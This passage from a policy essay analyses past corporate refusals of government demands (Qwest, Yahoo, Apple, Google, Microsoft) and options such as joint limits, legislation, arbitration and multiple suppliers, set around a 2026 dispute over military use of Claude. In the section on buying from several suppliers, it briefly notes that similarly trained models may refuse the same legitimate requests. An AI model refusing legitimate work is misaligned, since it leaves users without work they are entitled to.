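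If there was a penalty, it did not extend to the rest of the government. In July 2002 Qwest was on a team that won a 15-year contract with the Federal Aviation Administration. Its head of government sales, James Payne, who had attended the February 2001 meeting with Nacchio, said he had "never been more in demand", according to Route Fifty's *Qwest seeks edge in federal market* (2002). *Big telecom winner* (Roth, 2007) reported that five years later Qwest was one of three companies allowed to compete for federal telecoms work worth up to $48 billion. The disputed $200 million contract was less than 1% of the $21.3 billion that Qwest had told investors to expect in 2001. Prosecutors said Nacchio knew of a likely shortfall of $900 million, so the contract would not have been enough to meet the company's forecast.

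### Legal orders for data that only one company holds

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help collect the communications of people believed to be outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each. The order was legally binding, so Yahoo could not refuse simply by giving up a sale. It argued that the order violated its users' constitutional rights, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, ruled against it.

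When Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that the daily fine would have doubled every week. The fines would have totaled $1.75 million after one week, about $1.8 billion after ten weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. Yahoo began to comply while its appeal continued, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. The review court ruled against Yahoo on 22 August 2008, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

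A fine like this is coercive, but it isn't retaliation in the sense used for Anthropic's case, because it would have enforced the demand itself and stopped when Yahoo complied. Two courts also considered Yahoo's objections, a review that a supplier who loses a contract without explanation may never get.

Yahoo's defeat made refusal harder for other companies. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, showed them documents from the case to persuade them to hand over customer data. Those companies could then see that a rival had fought and lost.

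Apple did better in 2016, mainly because the government found another way to get the access it wanted. On 16 February a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had murdered 14 people in San Bernardino. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Apple was to remove the limit on password attempts and the function that erases the phone's data, and might have to write custom software to do so. Apple publicly opposed the order and asked the court to cancel it.

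Two days before the hearing, an outside party showed the FBI a possible method of unlocking the phone. The US Department of Justice (2016) told the court that people had kept offering help "as a result of the worldwide publicity and attention on this case". Apple's public refusal had therefore helped the government find a substitute. The FBI got into the phone, and the court withdrew its order at the government's request. In *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request*, the US attorney in charge said the government had ended the case "based solely" on this help. Courthouse News quotes Apple's reply that the case "should never have been brought". The court never ruled on whether a company must write software to defeat its own security.

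In January 2025 the UK Home Office gave Apple a much broader secret order, a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. The order was first reported to target Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps encryption keys only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if it receives a lawful request. Computer Weekly later reported that, according to a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", the order covered all data users store on iCloud. It also seems to have applied to users worldwide.

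The *Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK and said that existing users there would have to turn it off. This was only partly a refusal, though people often describe it as one. Apple did not build a way into the protected data of users worldwide, but UK users lost the protection, so Apple could again read much of what they stored and hand it over when the law required.

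The case is still unresolved. Apple complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance claims, and in April 2025 the tribunal rejected the Home Secretary's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. In August the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Few companies that refuse their own government can expect such powerful support. But the Home Office then issued another order, as Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports. The new order concerns users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, but Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, said on 4 August 2026 that the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint by Apple.

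### Google's exit from censored search in China

Google launched a Chinese search site in January 2006 and agreed to filter its results as Chinese law required. Four years later it changed its mind after tracing a cyberattack to China and finding evidence that outsiders were reading the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. On 12 January 2010 it announced that it was "no longer willing to continue censoring" results and might have to close the site. On 22 March, Google confirmed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that it had stopped censoring results, and it redirected mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

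The Chinese government condemned the move and later threatened not to renew the licence that Google needed to run its Chinese site. Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) describes Google's compromise, a page on the Chinese site with a link that users had to click to reach the Hong Kong site. The government renewed the licence that July.

The licence threat concerned the same service as the dispute, so it is weak evidence of wider retaliation. Some of Google's other trouble in China began before the dispute. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, notes that China was already blocking YouTube in March 2009 and that officials ordered Google to remove links to pornographic sites that June. Counting every later obstacle as punishment for Google's exit would therefore overstate the retaliation.

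Google did not report its Chinese revenue separately, so its loss is unknown, but its main rival, Baidu, was ready to serve the users it lost. Rebecca MacKinnon, a specialist in internet freedom, said that Baidu had consistently censored politically sensitive results "much more thoroughly" than Google's Chinese site. Users who switched were therefore worse off, which was the best argument for Google to stay in China. Google could reply that a foreign company that filters results lends the censorship system respectability. Google later reconsidered and worked on a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly, but told a Senate committee in 2019 that it had ended the project.

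### Customers that could buy elsewhere

The Pentagon could easily replace Google on Project Maven in 2018. Other large technology companies had sought the same contract, according to The Intercept (2019). After the public learned of Google's role in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and roughly a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics also objected. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

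Google finished the work it had agreed to do, so the Pentagon had time to find another supplier. AI News (2019) cites a Business Insider report that Palantir took over. Google's refusal may have delayed Maven but did not end it, and the project became the Palantir platform that later used Claude.

The pressure on Google in 2018 came from its staff and from academics, and the Pentagon gave it no ultimatum. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares the Maven protests of that year with Google's 2026 agreement for classified work, and concludes that employees now seem to have limited leverage. By the time of that agreement, Google had also dropped the ban on weapons work that it adopted after the protests.

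Police departments had even more suppliers to choose from when three large companies restricted the sale or use of their facial recognition technology in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling the technology altogether. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use to give Congress time to make rules, according to Fortune (2020). Microsoft promised not to sell to US police until there was a national law governing the technology.

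The three companies acted within days of one another, so none had to worry much about losing police customers to the other two. But most departments already bought from lesser-known firms (MarketBeat, 2021). One of these, Clearview AI, had about 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada. The withdrawals probably did more to promote regulation than to reduce police use of facial recognition. Congress had still not passed a national law the following May, when Amazon extended its pause indefinitely (ACLU, 2021).

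Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was closer to enforcing a usage limit against a military customer. In August the *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing a huge archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and told staff that it was enforcing its terms of service. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that, like every company, Microsoft decides "what products and services to offer to our customers".

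The unit had probably moved the archive by then. The *Guardian*, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that the data seemed to leave Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. A supplier that investigates carefully before enforcing a limit gives the customer time to leave, and stored data is much easier to move than a model built into a targeting system.

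Microsoft also kept most of its relationship with Israel. It continued to provide cybersecurity services, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). This gave Israel a reason not to escalate, since a wider dispute could have put services it still needed at risk. Microsoft also faced other pressures, including protests by its employees, and a second, outside review was under way when it announced the decision.

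### What changes the cost of refusing

Governments pressed hardest when they could not easily get what they wanted elsewhere. Only Yahoo could hand over its users' messages, and the NSA needed Qwest for a database that covered the whole country. Officials threatened both companies. The Pentagon and the police could buy from other suppliers, and no known penalty followed when companies refused them. Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well, because Claude was hard to replace when Hegseth made his threat.

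In the refusal game, having more rivals made refusing harder. These cases suggest that more rivals may also make punishment less likely, because a government that can buy elsewhere has less reason to coerce a company that refuses. Eight cases are too few to establish this, and the same pattern could arise because governments have strong legal powers over communications data and fewer over services they want to buy.

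A company's options also depend on whether the government uses a legal order or its purchasing power. A legal order usually specifies what the company must do, and often the consequences of not doing it. It also gives a court something to review, but the company cannot walk away, and it must comply if it loses. Pressure through purchasing leaves the company free to refuse, but officials can deny that a lost contract was connected to the refusal. Nacchio was never able to prove the connection. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's position would have been more like Yahoo's.

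Neither Anthropic's case nor any of these eight shows what happens when a company refuses a government that provides most of its income. Yahoo, Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft earned most of their money elsewhere, and the contract Nacchio said Qwest had lost was small compared with its total revenue. These companies may have refused because they could afford to.

Apple's public refusal won it supporters but also attracted the people who unlocked the phone. Qwest and Yahoo refused in secret, so they could not win customers by refusing, and officials could not accuse them of trying to embarrass the government. Secrecy did not protect either company from threats. It may have spared them public punishment, but two cases are too few to test that.

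### Why these cases give no rate of retaliation

The public knows about Qwest because its chief executive went on trial, and about the UK order because someone leaked it. Yahoo's court case was secret. The review court removed the company's name from the opinion it published in January 2009, and the government did not release the main documents until September 2014. Without the trial, the leak and the release, these three cases would be missing from the table, and other cases are almost certainly still missing.

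Companies that comply quietly leave the least evidence. An undated NSA slide, marked top secret, refers to alliances with "over 80 Major Global Corporations". It names Qwest alongside AT&T, Microsoft and others, so a company that refused one programme could still be a partner in something else. The slide does not show what the agency asked these companies to do, or how many refused a request.

Quiet refusals are also hard to find because neither companies nor officials have much reason to disclose them. A company may decide not to bid for a contract, or an official may drop a request after an awkward phone call with the company.

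Suppose governments make demands of 100 companies. Eighty comply, 16 refuse quietly and face no penalty, and four refuse, are penalized and sue. The public would see only the last four refusals, so the retaliation rate would appear to be 100%, although only four of the 20 companies that refused, or 20%, were penalized. The public would instead see no retaliation if the four penalized companies kept quiet to protect their chances of future work while the other 16 publicized their refusals.

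To fix this, a researcher would need a list of demands compiled before anyone knew how each company would respond. Counting more famous cases would not help, because the missing cases differ from the known ones. UK law makes it very difficult for an outsider to compile such a list. A company that receives a technical capability notice is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025).

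## What could change the incentive to refuse or to comply

In the refusal game, a company's choice depends on the value of the contract (*v*), what it gains if every limit survives (*b*), the business it wins by undercutting a rival (*x*), the goodwill it earns by refusing (*r*) and the penalty (*P*). Most proposals to change the incentive affect only one or two of these. For example, a law that abolished the penalty would still let a rival take the contract.

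### Limits that several developers hold together

If developers agreed to keep the same limit, none of them could gain x by dropping it. When x = 150 in the game, a company gains 50 by accepting while its rival holds. With a fine of more than 50 for breaking the agreement, each company would do better to hold as long as the other did. When x = 60, no fine would be necessary, because each company only needs to know that the other will hold.

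In the United States, such an agreement would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some joint refusals to deal as illegal boycotts whatever the justification. The closest precedent also involved a government customer. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington whom the city paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that low fees led to inadequate legal defence. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott.

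AI developers could reply that they would be seeking a limit on surveillance, whereas the lawyers wanted more money. They could cite the political boycott the Court protected in 1982, in which Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to buy from white merchants. But those residents were customers seeking equal rights, while AI developers compete with one another and would benefit if no rival could undercut them. Safety is not a reliable defence either, since in 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Each developer may still adopt the same limit independently, but it can drop that limit at any time.

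In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption. Their amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) would let companies share information about certain AI security risks. It would also let them coordinate to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. The amendment rules out boycotts under the information-sharing exemption but not under the exemption for coordinated limits, so it might allow some joint refusals.

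The senators' amendment would probably not have helped in the 2026 dispute. The risks it lists include biological and cyber weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models, and AI that people can no longer control, but not mass surveillance. A commander who chooses not to supervise a fully autonomous weapon has not lost the ability to do so, though developers might argue that such a weapon is out of control. The companies would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General, who serves the same president as the Secretary of War, could ask a court to stop them. The senators filed the amendment on 13 July, and the next day the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill it would have amended.

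Competitors have much more freedom to petition the government together than to refuse work together. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that joint lobbying generally does not violate antitrust law, even when the lobbyists want to harm a rival. The Washington lawyers were free to campaign together for higher fees, and broke the law only when they jointly refused to work.

Anthropic's case in Washington attracted several joint petitions. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs in its favour from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and a group of "Values-Led Investors", but none from a rival developer. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations asked the court to set the exclusion aside. A successful petition lowers P but doesn't change x, since a company can support a petition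 and still take the contract. OpenAI similarly opposed Anthropic's designation while signing its own agreement.

Even if joint limits were legal, the main objection would remain that a handful of companies would be deciding what the military may do. Anthropic defended its refusal partly by saying that the department could buy from someone else, a defence that would fail if every capable supplier joined the agreement. Any capable supplier that stayed out could take the contract and supply the disputed use.

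### Bills that would restrict the uses directly

Congress could ban a disputed use for everyone. A contract term allowing all lawful purposes would then no longer cover that use, so no supplier could gain by offering it, and the government would have no lawful reason to demand it.

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, 17 March | Ban autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, spying on Americans with AI, and nuclear launches by AI | Not passed |
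| Liccardo amendment, March | Stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse certain harmful uses | Rejected in committee |
| Gillibrand bill, 2 June | Ban most fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance with AI, and AI in nuclear launch or targeting | Not passed |
| Senate committee's defence bill, 10 June | Require human judgment and technical controls over autonomous weapons; ban nuclear launch decisions by AI | House and Senate negotiating |
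| Schiff–Banks amendment, 13 July | Exempt some joint limits on AI from antitrust law | Not adopted |

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the AI Guardrails Act, whose bans cover both of Anthropic's limits. Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), quotes her saying "Congress is behind" in setting such limits. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that she expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her proposals in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

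The committee mostly followed a milder bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the department's existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system must record how it selected targets. The draft also creates a register of failures and near misses. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

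These rules would ban a weapon that nobody could stop, but probably not one that chose its own targets and fired while an operator watched. Michael's laser could guard a sleeping base if someone was monitoring it and could switch it off. So under an all-lawful-purposes term, the department could still demand help with some of the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. But writing the human-judgment requirement into law would stop the department from dropping it on its own, which would strengthen contracts that rely on existing rules, like OpenAI's. The draft would do less about surveillance, where its protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

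Its fate was still uncertain in early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says the House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate never debated the committee's version, so staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited people who expected the final package as soon as that week. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering combining the package with a government funding bill. These reports do not mention whether the rules on autonomous weapons survived the talks.

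The bill expires if Congress does not enact it before 3 January 2027. Its expiry might help supporters of stricter limits, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House committee, has said he wants to examine contracts awarded to private companies. If he did, and this revealed what OpenAI, Google and xAI signed, developers would know better whether their rivals had kept their limits.

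### Whether companies should wait for Congress

Many people who dislike mass surveillance still agree with the department that elected officials should set the limits on it. Companies also disagree with one another, so if they set the limits, the country's rules could change when the government switches suppliers.

A company can reply that it had to decide before Congress did. Hegseth's deadline passed 18 days before Slotkin introduced her bill, and nine months later Congress still had not passed a law. Signing in February would have permitted the disputed uses during that time wherever existing law allowed them. A refusal can also give legislators a reason to act. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote his amendment in response to the dispute, and Slotkin may have been responding to it too.

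This reply works best while the law doesn't address autonomous weapons. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's rules, it would have decided to allow some of them under supervision, and Anthropic could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law by refusing to supply them. It would have to argue that Claude was too unreliable, or that a seller may decline to take part in something lawful. Both are reasonable arguments for withholding its own product, but not for trying to stop the department from using a rival's.

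### Narrowing the power to punish

Liccardo, a California Democrat, wanted to reduce the penalty for refusing. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have forbidden agencies to blacklist a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines.

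Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, thought the amendment did not belong in that law. French Hill, who chaired the committee, warned against undercutting government authority. He also said that somebody will always dislike some uses of defence purchases, and that this does not make the government's response to a supplier punitive. Both men said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

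Hill's concern about authority matters most when a supplier is uncooperative and its software is also insecure. Suppose a company refuses to allow a use, and the department later finds a serious flaw in its software. A broad ban on blacklisting companies that refuse could let the company delay its exclusion by suing over the department's motive. A narrower law could let officials act on a documented flaw but forbid them to treat the company's refusal of a contract term as the security risk. Judge Henderson reads FASCSA as requiring malicious intent, and Congress could achieve much of this by writing that reading into the statute.

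With the game's starting values, a company needs to be 88% confident that its rival will also refuse before it refuses. Removing the penalty would lower that threshold only to 79%. The change would matter far more to a company that feared a penalty several times the value of the contract.

The new Congress may be friendlier to such a law, but Trump could veto it. In Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Supporters would have a better chance if they attached the change to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year and enacted over Trump's veto in January 2021.

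### Procedures for disputed uses

A contract could also specify what happens when the parties disagree. Under the usual disputes clause in defence contracts, a supplier that objects to a use could have to support it while the dispute is being resolved.

The parties could instead agree to pause only the disputed use, and continue all other work, until a security-cleared arbitrator whom both accept makes a decision. The government would know that a dispute over protesters' phone records could not interrupt its missile warnings, and the supplier could object without risking the whole contract.

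A procedure like this is too slow for an emergency. Nobody can convene an arbitrator in the 90 seconds Michael allowed for shooting down a missile, so the parties would have to decide beforehand which kinds of interception the contract permits, and they might not foresee every case. Officials could also object that any such procedure gives a private company a role in military decisions, which is close to what Michael accused Anthropic of seeking. Restricting the arbitrator to a short written list of uses would reduce this problem, though the department might still reject any outside decision about an operation.

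### Guaranteed transition periods

If a contract requires the supplier to keep serving the government for six months after either side ends it, officials have less reason to fear losing access to a model during a war, and so a weaker security case for punishing a refusal. Hegseth ordered such a transition period and Amodei offered to support one, but only after the relationship had broken down. If the contract had guaranteed it, neither side would have had to rely on the other's promise.

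The trade associations' brief explains why contractors need time too. Contractors use Claude to write code, test security and run internal processes, and often cannot tell later which lines of a program it wrote. A contractor that has to remove Claude may therefore need to search through years of work before it can certify anything.

A paid transition would also help the company that refuses. If v = 200 is one year's income, six more months of pay would leave a company that holds alone with zero instead of a loss of 100. If the other outcomes stay the same, it would then need to be about 83% sure that its rival will hold, down from 88%. If the law also removed the penalty, the threshold would fall to 56%. The two changes together lower the threshold much more than either does alone.

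The contract would have to specify which uses continue during those six months. If the disputed use continued, the refusal would have no effect until the transition ended. If it stopped immediately, the government would not get the full protection it had been promised. The most workable rule would probably be for the supplier to continue what it already provided and add nothing new. Anthropic could have accepted that rule in February, since the department had never used Claude under a contract that allowed the two disputed uses.

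### Buying from several suppliers

The department has gone furthest with this change, having signed agreements with eight companies by May. Wei and Shu suggest testing whether a military system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. To pass, the military would need to put every model's answers into a common format, control when it moves to a new version, and plan how to work with reduced capability if no replacement were ready.

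A refusal does less damage to a government that can pass this test, so officials have less need to threaten anyone. Refusing may also cost the company less. If the government divides a contract worth 200 equally among four suppliers, a company that refuses loses 50 instead of 200. If there is no penalty, goodwill worth 50 offsets that loss.

But the supplier also loses bargaining power. With four similar models in the same system, the department could move the work to the other three without the months it needed to replace Claude, and the company's usage limit would probably end with its contract. Having several suppliers therefore makes refusal safer for both sides but less likely to prevent the disputed use.

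The design could also weaken the technical safeguards that OpenAI relies on. Wei and Shu want the state to control the rules for refusing requests, so that no supplier can set the limits of a military operation. If the department applied this fully, OpenAI could no longer enforce its contract with filters it runs at its own discretion. It could rely only on the contract's wording and whatever behaviour it had trained into the model.

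Having several suppliers does not always give a government independent alternatives, because models trained in similar ways may refuse the same legitimate requests. Each model also needs testing and clearance, so a small ally might be able to afford only one or two.

### Company structure and ownership

A company can prepare for a dispute by keeping government sales to a small share of its revenue, as they were at Anthropic. This doesn't change v, but the company can more easily survive losing it.

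If only companies that earn little from governments can afford to refuse them, the companies that specialise in military work will be the least able to refuse. They are also likely to receive the most sensitive requests. A company that earns little directly from governments can still underestimate its exposure if, like Anthropic, it relies on cloud providers that have their own government business to protect.

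Public-benefit status gives directors some legal protection for an unprofitable refusal. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. They can therefore defend such a refusal as part of their job. Directors of ordinary corporations also have wide discretion and could usually justify a refusal as good for the company's reputation, so public-benefit status adds less protection than it might seem to.

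Public-benefit status does not require a company to refuse. OpenAI's main business has been a public-benefit corporation since 2025, and it accepted the all-lawful-purposes term. Directors could reasonably decide that supplying the military under some limits serves the public better than leaving the work to a less careful rival. Generally, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the public purpose.

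A stock market listing adds owners who may care mainly about the share price, though Anthropic's founders kept enough votes to resist them on most matters. That control would also let the founders drop the usage limits even if most other shareholders wanted to keep them.

A listing also gives officials a visible way to hurt the company. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were trading about 10% below the previous day's close before the market opened. They were already falling when he spoke, so the drop is poor evidence that he affected the price, and they had recovered by the end of the month. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". His reaction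 suggests that punishing a widely owned company can hurt officials politically, although one commentator's remark is weak evidence.

### Whether punishing one supplier deters others

The trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies sell to the government because they expect stable rules and a legal way to settle disputes. If officials can turn a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding of security risk, the associations argued, companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the danger, and the department would lose access to products it needs. They added that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where practicable, which normally means accepting commercial terms.

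The argument is plausible for a company like Anthropic before the dispute, which had a small government business and a much larger private one. If government sales bring in 1% of a company's profits, even a small chance of losing a tenth of the rest could outweigh that gain. The government can reply that a supplier avoids this risk by accepting the standard terms, and that a company unwilling to accept them would never have been a dependable supplier.

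The associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who had to rework their products. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote of a "ripple of uncertainty" through the industry in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. These problems affect companies that use Claude or sell alongside it. The brief names no company that stopped selling to the government because of the designation, and gives no figures for departures. The associations' members also wanted the exclusion lifted for their own reasons, since many of them had built Claude into their products.

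The behaviour of the large suppliers suggests the opposite. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the department announced its agreements with eight technology companies. The penalties had not driven these companies out of military work, and may have made them more willing to accept the department's terms. Deterring other companies from refusing would suit officials who wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

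Smaller companies could still be avoiding the department's AI contracts unnoticed, because firms rarely announce a decision not to bid. A researcher could count the software firms bidding for these contracts before and after February 2026, and compare the change with the change in bidding for similar state government contracts. The researcher would also need to record each bidder's usage limits, because firms with limits might leave without reducing the total number of bidders, and fewer of the remaining bidders would then be willing to refuse the department anything.
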